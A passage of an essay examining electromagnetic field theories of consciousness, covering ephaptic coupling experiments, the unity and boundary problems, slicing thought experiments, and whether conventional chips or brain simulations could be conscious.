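The most striking evidence comes from *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically* (Chiang et al., 2019), a study by Dominique Durand's laboratory of slices of mouse hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. Slow waves of activity travelled along the slices at about 0.1 metres per second. They kept travelling at the same speed after drugs blocked the synapses and the gap junctions, tiny channels that connect some neurons directly. Applying a field as weak as the tissue's own could slow or stop the waves.

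The researchers then cut a slice in two. To make sure that no fibres still connected the pieces, they separated them and put them back together, leaving a gap visible under the microscope. A wave arriving at one side of the cut could start a wave on the other. Their explanation met with some incredulity, and they write in Physiology News that they have kept trying to disprove it, without success.

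Chemicals drifting across the gap are an unlikely explanation, because a potassium ion takes about 2.5 seconds to diffuse a tenth of a millimetre, while a wave moving at 0.1 metres per second covers that distance in 1 millisecond. The electric field crosses the gap almost instantly, but the wave is much slower because the cells on the far side have to respond before they can pass it on. They do this through slow calcium spikes in their dendrites, according to a summary reproduced in *New form of neural communication at a distance* (Bownds, 2019). *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* later reported similar results in six slices for waves too weak to make neurons fire. Laser-triggered waves of 5 to 50 Hz crossed a complete cut at 0.10 to 0.13 metres per second.

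These waves would take about a second to travel 10 centimetres, which is far too slow to connect distant parts of a human brain in time for a perception. The two halves of the slice also had to be very close together. Strupp (2024), in *A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness*, cites evidence from people whose surgeons cut the fibres between the hemispheres to treat epilepsy. After a complete cut, the slow waves of deep sleep are no longer synchronised across the two hemispheres, and generalised seizures no longer spread from one to the other. Slow waves and seizures produce the strongest synchronised fields in the cortex. If those fields can't recruit neurons in the other hemisphere, the weaker fields in a waking brain almost certainly can't.

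### Field effects in living animals

Some neurons in living animals affect one another through the voltage outside them. A fruit fly's taste neurons sit in small groups inside hollow hairs. The fluid in each hair is partly isolated from the rest of the body, so an active neuron changes the voltage around its neighbour enough to make it fire less. The 2025 research that McFadden cites concerns the role of HCN channels in this interaction. These channels open when the membrane voltage becomes more negative and let in positive ions that raise it again, so they can limit how much one neuron suppresses another. However, human cortical neurons aren't enclosed like this, and nobody has shown that the human version of the channel limits suppression in this way in our brains.

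*Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum* examined Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry the output of the cerebellum's surface layers. These cells fire quite regularly. When one fires, its electric field can shift the timing of the cell next to it, an effect called ephaptic coupling, so that the two become better aligned. Yet people with severe damage to the cerebellum move clumsily but are plainly conscious, and most researchers doubt that the cerebellum contributes much to experience. If they are right, a field can influence when neurons fire without producing any experience.

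In 2019 Matthew Krause, Christopher Pack and colleagues recorded from single neurons in macaques while passing a weak alternating current through the scalp. The field inside the brain was no stronger than about 1 V/m. As in the slices, it changed the timing of spikes but not their number. The effect depended on the frequency of the current and the area targeted, and it reached deep brain structures. The monkeys could feel the current on their skin, which might have affected their neurons indirectly, but in a later experiment the group numbed the skin and the effect remained.

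The same group reported in 2022 that the effect depends on whether the neurons are already following a brain rhythm. The applied current easily set the timing of neurons that weren't following a rhythm, but it often made neurons already locked to one fire less regularly, because it competed with that rhythm. So a field of natural strength does influence neurons in an alert animal, but it is only one of several influences and often not the strongest. An applied current also reaches a large volume of brain and is much more uniform than the brain's own field, so the experiments don't show how much neurons in an undisturbed brain affect one another through their fields.

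Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller tried to answer that question with recordings from monkeys that had to briefly remember a location on a screen and then look at it. Their 2022 paper reported the stable field that McFadden relies on. In 2023 they extended the analysis to two connected areas at the front of the brain and reported evidence that the field guides the neurons' activity.

They calculated the field from a model of a cortical circuit fitted to the recordings, rather than measuring it directly. A field calculated this way can't contain information that the recordings and the model lack, so it can be smoother than them but can't store a memory better. It can still be better at predicting what individual neurons will do. Similarly, the average direction of a crowd leaving a stadium may predict a person's next step better than their own last step does, even though the average doesn't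 push anyone. To show that the field affects the neurons, an experimenter would have to change the field and see whether the memory changed.

### MRI scanners, magnetic pulses and household wiring

If experience is an electromagnetic field, other fields should disturb it. A typical hospital MRI scanner has a magnetic field of 3 tesla, at least 3 trillion times as strong as the brain's magnetic field measured outside the head. But people lie in scanners for an hour and think normally, apart from some dizziness. People also live among wiring, radios and phones without noticing any effect on their experience.

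McFadden and Pockett reply that these outside fields have the wrong strength and frequency to interact with brain activity, and that they barely affect the EEG. McFadden adds that evolution and development have tuned the brain to its own signals, so an outside field might disrupt a thought but couldn't form one.

The physics mostly supports the first part of this reply. A constant magnetic field doesn't produce an electric field in a head that is keeping still. A changing one does, and at a distance r from the centre of the head its strength is about:

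E = (r/2) × (rate of change of the magnetic field)

The magnetic field from household wiring is about 0.1 microtesla and alternates 50 times a second, so it changes at up to about 0.00003 tesla per second. This induces an electric field of about a millionth of a volt per metre near the surface of the brain, 8 centimetres from its centre.

| Source | Electric field in the brain (V/m) | How fast it changes |
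|---|---|---|
| The brain's own activity | up to 5 | mostly below 100 Hz |
| Weakest field that affected the ferret slices | 0.5 | constant or about 1 Hz |
| Household wiring | 0.000001 | 50 or 60 Hz |
| Main magnet of a scanner, head still | 0 | constant |
| Smaller switching magnets of a scanner | 1 | about 1,000 Hz |
| Mobile phone held to the ear | 10 or more | about a billion Hz |
| Magnetic stimulation pulse | 100 | less than a thousandth of a second |

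Household wiring produces fields much weaker than the brain's own. Scanners and phones can produce fields as strong as the brain's, but these reverse too quickly for a neuron's membrane to follow. This is a problem for McFadden's prediction about radio and microwave fields, because the membrane's slowness would be enough to explain a null result.

Magnetic pulses affect experience, but they are at least 20 times stronger than the brain's own fields, not about equal to them as McFadden says, which is why they can make neurons fire directly. MacIver mentions the dizziness people feel in scanners as further evidence, but the usual explanation is that the magnet pushes on electric currents in the fluid of the inner ear.

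The reply so far explains why outside fields don't affect neurons, and therefore why people in scanners don't say anything odd, but not why their experience stays the same. Fields add together, so the total field in the head of someone in a scanner or on the phone is the brain's field plus the outside one. If experience is the total field, it should change a good deal, whether or not any neuron responds.

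McFadden can answer that only the part of the field that influences neurons is conscious. This fits his theory, but it means the experience depends partly on how sensitive the neurons are. Of two identical fields, one could then be conscious and the other not, depending on the cells around them. Pockett has a harder time answering, because she thinks the spatial pattern itself is the sensation and needn't affect any neuron. A constant magnetic field doesn't change the electric pattern, but a phone adds a pattern of its own. She would have to say that only slowly changing patterns count, and give a reason other than that neurons produce them.

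### A shield between the hemispheres

Strupp, who has his own version of the field theory, accepts that stimulating the brain can't settle the question. Any current or magnetic pulse strong enough to change the brain's field also acts on the channels in its neurons, so defenders of ordinary neural theories can always attribute the effect to the neurons. He therefore suggests blocking the field instead of adding to it.

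Strupp proposes a test during awake brain surgery, in which the surgeon would briefly slide an electrically shielding membrane into the gap between the two hemispheres without cutting any tissue. The membrane could also go into the lateral sulci, the deep grooves on the sides of the brain. If experience depends on a single field that includes both hemispheres, the patient should notice something, perhaps confusion, a sense of detachment or even a split in consciousness. If only the wiring matters, the patient should notice nothing, a result that Strupp says would challenge the idea of an integrating field.

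This is a better design than stimulation, but neither outcome would show quite what Strupp says. McFadden's theory predicts little change, because the fibres between the hemispheres would be intact and his relays of synchronised neurons would keep working. A null result would therefore count against Strupp's theory but hardly at all against McFadden's. The shield would also be incomplete, because the hemispheres are joined by tissue that conducts current.

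A positive result would also be hard to interpret. The membrane would press on the cortex and the blood vessels beside it, so the surgeon would need to compare it with an otherwise identical membrane that didn't shield anything. Even if only the shielding membrane had an effect, it would have changed the fields around nearby neurons, and the ephaptic experiments suggest that this can change when those neurons fire. Strupp wants to change the field without affecting the neural network. But the patient has to say that something feels different, which can't happen unless something has affected the neurons that control speech.

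He also suggests a test of his claim that a sensation depends on its contrast with all the other sensations the brain could be having. If researchers kept someone's visual system active while briefly silencing the areas that handle another sense, such as hearing, what the person saw should become less rich. But silencing those neurons would stop their signals as well as their contribution to the field, so the result could fit many theories.

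### From influence to experience

There is now good evidence that weak fields can change the timing of spikes, and suggestive evidence that they do so in healthy waking brains. McFadden's theory needs this influence, but it doesn't follow that the field is conscious. Temperature and the amount of potassium in the surrounding fluid also affect when neurons fire, but that isn't a reason to identify either with experience.

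More precise experiments on the field's influence can't close this gap. Suppose someone cancelled the field in a person's visual cortex, and the person reported that colours had faded. On McFadden's view, the colours faded because the field is the experience. On an ordinary neural view, they faded because the neurons lost a signal that had been helping them to fire together, and this changed their activity. Both views predict the same report and a change in recordings from the neurons. If the recordings showed no change, the report would not have changed either.

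McFadden therefore needs a reason other than the field's effects to prefer it to neurons as the physical basis of consciousness. His main reason is that experience is unified, and neurons can't be because each has its own separate signal.

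## Does a field explain why experience is unified and where it ends?

Someone at a concert can hear a violin, see the player's red dress and feel an itch, all as parts of one experience. McFadden thinks that only a field could join them. His argument runs as follows:

1. Experience is unified, in that a person is aware of many things together.
2. Information spread over separate neurons is not physically unified.
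3. The brain's electromagnetic field is one physical thing that carries information from many neurons at once.
4. So the field is a better candidate than the neurons for being the experience.

The argument also assumes that a unified experience must have a unified physical basis. McFadden bases this assumption on the physicist Rolf Landauer's claim that information is physical, and reasons that if consciousness contains integrated information, something physical must hold that information in an integrated form.

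Few people would deny the first premise outright, though some suspect that the unity of experience is an illusion. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, reply that an illusion of unity would still be an experience in which many things appear together, so a theory would have to explain it. They are right, but the explanation need not involve a unified object. For example, the sentence "the red bus is moving" presents one situation, although its letters are separate marks on a page.

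### Are neurons less unified than a field?

For the second premise, McFadden borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined a visitor touring the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asking where the university was. A university combines application forms, exam results and timetables when it decides whom to admit, but no single object holds all this information at once. McFadden thinks that neurons and ordinary logic gates likewise combine information only through a chain of causes over time. Some individual neurons respond to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but such a neuron has only a firing rate, which can't contain everything the person sees.

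A point in a field can't contain it either. At any instant, the electric field at one point is described by three numbers, one for each direction in space. Many different patterns of neural activity would produce the same three numbers, so they aren't enough to identify the activity. McFadden says that the information is nevertheless available at every point, and compares the field to a television signal that a thousand phones can pick up in different places. But a phone recovers the programme by integrating the signal at one place over time, and McFadden says that integration in time can't be the basis of consciousness.

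If the field holds a whole experience at one moment, it must therefore do so through its different values at different places. Its values in the auditory cortex and the visual cortex are separate facts about places several centimetres apart, much like the firing of two neurons. The field is continuous, but that isn't enough to unite them. Air temperature also varies smoothly from Lima to Oslo, and this doesn't unite the weather in the two cities in any interesting sense. Continuity also doesn't rule out neurons, because their electrons, as Barrett notes, are ripples in a field too.

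McFadden has a better answer, based on overlap. The electrons in a benzene molecule spread around its ring of six carbon atoms, so he counts their information as physically unified. Heavier particles are far more localised, and the information in one neuron's molecules doesn't overlap with that in another's. Many neurons' contributions to the electromagnetic field do overlap, because they extend through the same space. How much this difference matters depends on what happens where the contributions overlap.

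### What happens when two signals overlap

The electric fields produced by different groups of neurons add together, with almost no other interaction. If the neurons responding to the red dress produce a field E₁ at some point and those responding to the violin produce E₂, the total field there is E₁ + E₂. Brain tissue is nearly linear at these frequencies, meaning that twice the current produces twice the voltage, so neither contribution alters the other. If E₁ vanished, E₂ would stay the same unless the neurons producing it also changed.

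A field theorist could point out that energy doesn't add so simply. The energy at a point is proportional to the square of the field:

(E₁ + E₂)² = E₁² + E₂² + 2E₁E₂

Suppose the two fields point the same way and measure 2 and 1 volts per metre. Their separate energies are 4 and 1 units, but their combined energy is 9, so 4 units exist only because both signals are present. This might appeal to Jones, who thinks the field's energy is what is conscious. But the energy stored across a neuron's membrane also depends on the square of the voltage, so two inputs to one neuron can produce the same kind of extra energy. If that extra energy binds a dress to a violin in the field, it should bind them in a single cell too.

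Anything that depends on both signals, such as a decision to clap when the violinist bows, needs a component that responds nonlinearly to their sum. In the brain that component is the membrane, and in McFadden's field version of a logic gate it is the receiver. McFadden replies that the receiver could be anywhere in the overlapping fields, so the computation exists throughout that space, but only the sum exists throughout it. The signals are combined in separate membranes after they arrive. If this rules out neurons as the basis of a unified experience, it also rules out the loop between neurons and field.

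He could retreat to the claim that the field only has to hold the signals in one place, not combine them. But signals can be in one place without being unified in the relevant sense, just as a poem and a shopping list can be on the same sheet of paper without forming a single text.

Split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the fibres between the hemispheres, are the hardest case for the argument. On a common reading, each hemisphere has its own consciousness, although the two still share one electromagnetic field. McFadden answers that the surgery also cuts the relays of synchronised neurons that carry conscious information across the brain, so the patient loses what he calls "the unification provided by networks of synchronously firing neurons". This answers the objection, but it means that one field can contain two minds and that the wiring determines whether there is one or two.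 The unity of the field therefore can't explain the unity of experience.

### Where one mind ends

If a single continuous field were enough for a single experience, there would be only one experience in the universe, because the field doesn't stop at the skull. The question what fixes where one conscious subject ends and the rest of the world begins is the boundary problem. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked in 1951 why consciousness belongs to a body, when neither a cell nor a state seems to have it, and the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg set out the problem in detail in 1998. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy divide it into five questions:

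- Why does experience have a sharp edge, with some things in it and everything else outside?
- Do parts of a brain have experiences of their own, and if so, why is ours not one of those?
- Do larger systems, such as choirs or cities, have experiences?
- Why can't one person feel what another feels?
- How does one bounded experience follow another so smoothly that a person seems to continue through time?

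The fourth question is the easiest for field theorists. The magnetic field outside a head is at most about 1,000 femtotesla. If a field of that strength, alternating at 40 Hz, filled a neighbour's head, the formula for household wiring gives an electric field near the surface of the neighbour's brain of:

0.04 m × 2π × 40 per second × 10⁻¹² tesla = 10⁻¹¹ volts per metre

This is about 100,000 times weaker than the field from the wiring, which has no known effect. McFadden adds that the conducting fluid around the brain screens out external fields. Jones locates experience only in the strong fields very close to ion currents, and these fields fade long before they reach another head.

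These answers explain why two people sitting together don't share thoughts, since neither brain's neurons respond to the other's field, but not why there are two experiences. The two fields overlap and add, so nothing in the field marks where one person stops. One could set a minimum strength, but the field varies so much from place to place that any cut-off would probably divide one brain into many islands. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy make a similar objection to Jones, because a brain contains many strong local fields and its owner seems to have only one experience. The psychologist Lawrence Ward and the physicist Ramón Guevara choose the field that the thalamus generates, because they think it models the outside world, the self and the actions available. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that a computer playing Go with a camera and a robotic hand would meet a minimal version of that condition.

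Some field theorists accept that minds can merge. Hunt and colleagues describe a proposal that people whose brain fields synchronise through shared behaviour could form a group consciousness. The brain fields of singers in a choir may well synchronise, but one brain's field is so weak inside another head that the synchrony must come from the sound.

Theories that don't involve fields also have a boundary problem. Causal influence passes continuously from brain to hand to keyboard, so a theory that identifies experience with a pattern of influence has to explain why that pattern doesn't include the hand and keyboard.

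### Pockets in the field

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's own solution uses topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. A stretched ring, for example, is still a ring until it breaks. They suggest that the brain's field may fold into closed pockets that temporarily stop exchanging energy with the surrounding field at the same frequencies. Each pocket would be a separate subject, with a sharp boundary that doesn't depend on an observer. As a model, they cite knotted beams of light, which are solutions of the ordinary equations of electromagnetism.

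The pocket that constitutes a person's experience might be several centimetres wide and last a few milliseconds before another replaced it. Experience would seem continuous because each pocket encloses short-term memory activity that carries information about the moments before. There might be billions of other pockets, larger and smaller, each with its own rudimentary experience. Rosenberg called a view of this kind "panpsychism run wild". Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that nobody finds it absurd that a body contains some 30 trillion cells. But unlike cells, which biologists can count, a pocket without access to memory or speech could never give any sign of its experience.

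They also think that pockets have an advantage over synchrony. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, but not about whether a region is closed. This is true but makes little practical difference. For two points 10 centimetres apart and an observer walking past at 1.5 metres per second, the disagreement is:

(1.5 m/s × 0.1 m) / (speed of light)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds

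A gamma cycle is more than ten thousand trillion times longer. This would be a problem only for a theory that required perfect synchrony, and neurons never fire in perfect synchrony.

The proposal needs evidence of such pockets in brains, and the physics looks unfavourable. Light can fold into a small knot because its wavelength is less than a thousandth of a millimetre. An electromagnetic wave at 40 Hz has a wavelength of hundreds of metres even inside brain tissue, so it can't fold up within a few centimetres.

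The lines of the brain's slow electric field can't form closed loops, because they always run from higher to lower potential and so can't return to where they started. Changing magnetic fields add a component to the electric field that can form loops, but in the brain it is vastly weaker. Magnetic field lines do close, but a closed line doesn't enclose a volume, just as a hoop hanging in a room doesn't separate the air inside it from the rest.

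An electric field can contain a closed surface that no field line crosses. For example, if a current source and a matching sink lie in a steady background current that flows in the direction from source to sink, all the current from the source ends at the sink. It stays inside an egg-shaped region, and the background current flows around it. But the surface can't keep outside signals out, because fields add everywhere. When a neuron outside it becomes active, the neuron's field adds to the field inside and changes the surface's shape.

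Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose simulations and experiments to look for pockets. For their theory to hold, any pockets found would have to be present in waking and dreaming but not in dreamless sleep, and one pocket at a time would have to enclose the activity of short-term memory. Even then, short-term memory would explain why experience seems continuous and why people can report only one of the many experiences in their heads, and a computational theory could give the same explanation.

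### Slicing a computer in two

The boundary problem takes a different form for computational theories. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have one experience between them or two, even though the physical facts are not in dispute. The answer matters morally because if there were only one experience, copying a brain in agony would add no suffering. He argues that there are two, and considers what this implies for computers. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the problem with a computer whose copper wires someone gradually divides with insulation, until there are two computers running the same program.

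Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022), in *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, designed a computer that is easier to divide. It runs on water, with a stream standing for 1 and no stream for 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and fall into a cup that feeds the output pipe, but a single stream shoots past the cup. Enough of these and similar gates could run any program. Pressing a button slides a thin sheet into every pipe and gate along the direction of flow, dividing each stream in two. Dye added on one side no longer reaches the other. There are now two computers running the same program with the same total amount of water, and pressing the button again rejoins them.

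Suppose computational functionalism counts the program as conscious. If there are now two experiences, a sheet has doubled the amount of experience without adding any water, and more sheets could keep doubling it until the streams were too thin to work.

If there is still only one experience, it isn't clear what happens when the two halves begin to differ. Perhaps any difference, even one stray drop, creates a second experience. Perhaps the second experience arrives gradually, so that for a while there are one and a half. Or perhaps it appears at some threshold, where a tiny change doubles the total. Counting identical states as one experience also has strange moral consequences. If three people were suffering in slightly different ways, making their states identical might be a kindness, even if it made one of them feel worse, because there would then be only one sufferer.

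Campero and colleagues ask in a footnote whether the insulation is needed at all. The upper and lower halves of each wire already go through the right states before anyone divides them. An undivided computer might therefore have two experiences, or as many as there are ways of splitting its wires.

A functionalist can answer most of this by counting one experience before the slice and two after it. It isn't strange that the number rises without any new matter, since dividing a clump of bluebells also turns one plant into two. Before the slice, the halves of the stream aren't separate computers, because a disturbance in one spreads to the other, and a computation includes what the system would do if its inputs were different. But if the sheet has holes, the halves are partly separate, and there seems to be no exact number of holes at which two experiences become one. Bostrom accepts that the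 number of experiences can be fractional when a computer has unreliable parts or is only partly duplicated. Functionalists who reject fractional numbers will have to say that the number is sometimes indefinite.

Campero and colleagues class the slicing thought experiment among the objections that, if correct, make digital consciousness impossible. The thought experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it makes the number of experiences in a computer hard to settle but gives no reason to think the number is zero.

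### Can someone slice a field?

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think a field theory may avoid the slicing puzzle. Each half of a sliced field would have less energy than the whole, so there might be two subjects but no more consciousness in total. This assumes that the amount of consciousness depends on the field's energy, which is hard to reconcile with seizures, when the field is strong but the patient is unconscious. They also suggest that a conscious field, unlike a stream of water, may have no spare dimension along which to cut it. That is probably true of brains, but slicing a brain would also wreck its neural computation, so the fair comparison is with a field built to be sliced.

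Suppose an insulated tank of salt water has electrodes arranged so that its right half is a mirror image of its left. Suppose also that the field in the tank is of a kind that a field theory counts as conscious. By symmetry, no current crosses the middle, so placing a thin insulating sheet there leaves the field exactly the same everywhere. Yet with the sheet in place, a change in one half no longer affects the other.

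If an experience is identical to a pattern in the field, as Pockett holds, the number of experiences shouldn't change, since the pattern hasn't. Two tanks that could then behave independently would still share one experience until some small difference arose between them. McFadden could say that the number changes because the field's possible influence has changed. But then the number depends on what would have happened under other conditions, as it does for a computation.

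According to the topological proposal, the tank never held a single experience, because no field line crossed the middle even before the sheet went in. However, the smallest current across the middle of the undivided tank would join the two regions, reducing the number of subjects from two to one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object to computational theories because a trivial change can alter the number of subjects, and a theory that puts sharp boundaries in a field has the same consequence.

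## Why would a conventional chip lack these properties, and what hardware could have them?

Suppose a conventional computer simulates 10,000 neurons in a patch of cortex, and the simulated neurons settle into a 40 Hz rhythm. The program keeps a membrane voltage for each neuron, along with the state of its channels and synapses. It calculates how these values will change over the next 0.1 milliseconds, writes the new values to memory and starts again. One cycle of the rhythm lasts 25 milliseconds, so it takes:

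25 ms ÷ 0.1 ms = 250 updates

Detailed simulations often run more slowly than the tissue they imitate. If this one runs 30 times slower, each update takes 3 milliseconds and a full cycle takes 750 milliseconds. A graph of the results would show a 40 Hz rhythm, but the machine would complete only about 1.3 cycles per second in real time.

A conventional computer stores each simulated voltage as a pattern of 1s and 0s. As the voltage rises steadily from −65 to −63 millivolts, the number of 1s in a common 32-bit format goes from five to four to eight. The program can also store these patterns anywhere in memory, as long as it has a list of which address belongs to which neuron. Shuffling the addresses and updating the list would leave every result the same, but the charges in the memory chips would be in different places, so the field around them would have a different shape.

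If the program is accurate, and would also respond as the cortex does to inputs it never receives, a computational functionalist should say that a whole brain simulated this way would be conscious. Someone who thinks experience needs a physical rhythm, an electromagnetic field or a living membrane should say it wouldn't be.

### What is missing from the program

It is hard to show that the computer has no rhythm, because its memory goes through a similar series of states every 750 milliseconds, and on a computer 30 times faster it would do so 40 times a second. A rhythm theorist therefore has to say more precisely what kind of rhythm counts. The natural answer is a rise and fall in some physical quantity, such as voltage, across many parts that act on one another. In the cortex, current from a basket cell holds down the voltage of the pyramidal cells around it. In the computer, the processor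 subtracts one number from another and writes the result to memory, but the memory cells that hold the two numbers never act on each other.

The chip also lacks the simulated neurons' synchrony. When two neurons spike in the same simulated step, a single processor may calculate their spikes up to 3 milliseconds apart. A machine with many processors handles many neurons at once, but which ones depends on how the programmer divided up the work, not on which neurons fire synchronously.

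The program could include the effects of the brain's field by adding up the potential that all the simulated currents produce at each neuron and adjusting that neuron's voltage accordingly. The simulated neurons would then respond to the field as real ones do, but the machine would contain no field with the strength and shape of the one in the cortex. If the chip's own field were the experience, shuffling the addresses would change the experience without changing anything the program did.

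A conventional chip has no living membrane. A program simulating a neuron might record that 12% of its sodium channels are open, but no sodium moves. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument from Ned Block for why this might matter, based on comb jellies, which may have been the first animals. During at least one stage of their lives, their nervous system is entirely electrical, with chemical synapses only where it meets the environment. Most other animals with nervous systems, including all the strong candidates for consciousness, combine electrical signals inside neurons with chemical signals between them. Block therefore suggests that consciousness may require the electrochemical mechanism itself, not just the computation it performs.

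This evidence is weak because it rests on one branch of the animal kingdom, which differs from the others in many ways. Comb jellies may be poor candidates for consciousness just because they never evolved complex behaviour. Block's claim is also less strict than a requirement for life. He thinks other ions could replace sodium, potassium and calcium, and it remains open whether an artificial device could reproduce the mechanism.

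### Chips have synchrony and fields of their own

A computer chip is far more synchronous than any brain. A typical processor's clock ticks about 3 billion times a second, and at each tick millions of small storage units called registers update almost simultaneously. The phase-locking value between two parts that follow the same clock is close to 1.

Chips also have strong fields. If two wires 50 nanometres apart differ by 0.7 volts, the field between them is about:

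0.7 V / 0.00000005 m = 14 million volts per metre

The electric field inside a chip's transistors is slightly stronger than the field across a neuron's membrane and millions of times stronger than the field that neurons share. If any synchrony or any strong field were enough for consciousness, a phone would be a better candidate than a person, so proponents of a theory that excludes chips have to specify which kind of synchrony or field counts.

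Frequency alone can't distinguish a conscious brain from a conventional chip, since many simple processors still work if an engineer slows the clock to 40 ticks a second, and hardly anyone would think this made them conscious. Information seems a more promising criterion, but a chip's field also contains a good deal of information about what the chip is doing. The clock signal carries almost none because it is the same at every tick, much like the regular waves of a seizure, but the signals that carry data vary, and the field varies with them. Eavesdroppers have even recovered secret encryption keys by measuring the field next to a working chip.

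A rhythm theorist could say that the parts must synchronise by influencing one another, as neurons in a patch of cortex do. A chip's registers keep time because one clock generator drives them all. The phase-locking value can't distinguish these cases, but they are physically different. Requiring mutual influence is probably the best way to exclude the clock. However, a rhythm can't be disqualified just because it comes from one source, since on Llinás's theory the central thalamus supplies a common rhythm to much of the cortex. The relevant difference is that the cortex also influences the thalamus, whereas the registers don't affect the clock's timing.

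McFadden excludes the conventional chip because its field doesn't influence how its components work. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* notes that engineers work hard to stop a computer's components from affecting one another through their fields, because this interference can ruin a chip's performance. Brains were not engineered to prevent it, so interference was inevitable as they grew and their neurons became more densely packed.

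Digital chips remove interference in two ways. Suppose a chip treats any voltage below 0.2 volts as a 0 and any voltage above 0.5 volts as a 1. A stray 0.05 volts from a neighbouring wire then usually changes nothing. It may make a signal arrive slightly late, but the register reads the signal only at the next clock tick, so the delay disappears too. Neurons have no such protection, so a weak field can shift the timing of their spikes, and they pass the shift on to the cells they contact.

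So nothing in the chip uses the information in its field, and on McFadden's theory that is enough to make the field unconscious. Pockett can't use this argument, because she thinks a conscious field needn't influence anything. She has to rely on the field's layered shape instead. But a modern chip has many layers of wiring, and some stacks of wires probably match her sequence of charges by chance, so she would also need to say how large the pattern must be and how slowly it must change.

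McFadden goes further and argues that computers without conscious fields can't have general intelligence. His example is working out how to free a rope caught in the spokes of a bicycle wheel, which he thinks requires grasping the situation as a whole. But the lack of a conscious field doesn't imply a lack of general intelligence. If the field helps people solve the problem, it does so by changing when neurons fire, and the simulation can calculate those changes. Campero and colleagues note that such calculations might not always be possible, because Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that some differential equations have solutions no digital computer can calculate. But nobody has shown that the brain depends on such solutions, and noise would make it hard for the brain to use them. Near −65 millivolts, the 32-bit format can distinguish voltages about 0.000008 millivolts apart, and a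 neuron's random fluctuations are at least 25,000 times larger.

### Simulating a rhythm and having one

A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. Whether a simulated brain would be conscious depends on whether experience is more like wetness or more like addition. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to make the question more precise by distinguishing four relations a machine can have to a brain:

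- In external simulation, an observer interprets the machine's states as standing for the brain's states.
- In implementation, the machine's states change as the computation requires, across the whole range of possible inputs and not only on one run.
- In intrinsic realization, the machine implements the computation, and the states that matter are real divisions in the machine, which make a difference to how it behaves when someone interferes with it.
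- In duplication, the machine also reproduces the relevant physical make-up of the brain.

They argue that if consciousness is a matter of computation, it requires intrinsic realization. Duplication is more than is needed, and external simulation is too weak because an observer can interpret almost anything as representing a brain.

A small example shows what intrinsic realization requires. Kanai and Ma describe a system with two variables, x and y, and an input, u, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step:

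new x = old y

new y = old x, flipped if u is 1

If x starts at 0, y starts at 1 and u stays at 0, then x alternates between 0 and 1 in a simple rhythm. If someone resets y to 0 at the start, both variables stay at 0 and there is no rhythm.

A machine with one register for x and another for y responds to this interference in the same way, so it realizes the system. A recording that plays 0, 1, 0, 1 doesn't realize it, because the recording contains no y to reset. Neither does a table that lists the correct output for every possible series of inputs, even though it gives the right answer to inputs it has never received. Kanai and Ma also reject an "unfolded" circuit, which has a separate component for y at each step. Holding y at 0 in that circuit would require holding all of those components at 0, because no single part plays the role of y over time.

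The cortex program seems to do well on this test, because changing one simulated neuron's stored voltage would affect later activity much as the same change would in real cortex. But Kanai and Ma say only that an ordinary computer "may or may not" realize the relevant structure. The question is hard because a program could move each neuron's voltage to a new address at every update, so that no single physical part held it for long. Ordinary computers already do something like this when they copy values between memory and the processor. If a voltage that keeps moving still counts as one part of the system, it is unclear why the unfolded circuit's y shouldn't. If it doesn't count, ordinary computers may realize very little of what they compute.

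Whether the computer matches the cortex also depends on the level of description. They match in terms of neurons, but not in terms of transistors and ion channels. Under integrated information theory, the right level is the one at which integrated information is greatest, and the theory's supporters have argued that a stored-program computer fails its test for consciousness even when it is functionally equivalent to a conscious system. Kanai and Ma reply that treating the hardware elements as the basic units is itself a choice made from outside the system, but they admit that they have no rule of their own for choosing the level.

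Their main demand is that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must name the structure it lacks and explain why consciousness requires it. They list candidates such as electromagnetic fields, continuous change and flows of energy. Field theories and rhythm theories clearly meet the first half of this demand, unlike the bare remark that a simulation isn't the real thing. These theories do much worse on the second half, because they don't explain why a field should feel like something when a calculation of its effects doesn't.

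Computational functionalists have an explanatory burden too. Kanai and Ma prove that if experience depends only on a system's intrinsic organization, then two systems with the same organization have the same experiences. They acknowledge that the result follows almost immediately from their definitions. A field theorist can accept the proof and either deny that experience depends only on organization in Kanai and Ma's sense or include the field in the organization that a machine must reproduce. On either view, a program that simulates the cortex would not reproduce its experiences.

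### Does computation include timing?

Whether computation is enough for consciousness depends heavily on what we count as computation. In the standard theory, a computation is a series of steps, and it doesn't matter how long each step takes. The cortex program therefore performs the same computation whether a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds or 750. Campero and colleagues report awkward questions that Derek Shiller has raised about this. If someone pauses a computation in the middle of an experience and restarts it 1,000 years later, does the experience last 1,000 years, or does the subject notice nothing? If each tick of the clock takes 1,000 years, does the experience come and go?

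One response is to make timing part of the computation, as J. Brendan Ritchie and Colin Klein do for real-time computing. The computer that controls a car's airbag fails at its task if it gives the right answer a second too late. If the brain's computation is like this, the slow cortex program doesn't perform it, and a computational functionalist can consistently say so. But a computer 30 times faster would perform it, so a timing requirement rules out slow computers but not conventional chips.

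It also matters what we measure the timing against. Running 30 times slower would be disastrous if the program were connected to a real body. But if it were connected to a simulated body in a simulated world that slowed down with it, all events would keep their relative timing. Someone who thinks such a brain isn't conscious because its rhythm is really at 1.3 Hz has to explain why experience depends on a clock outside the simulation.

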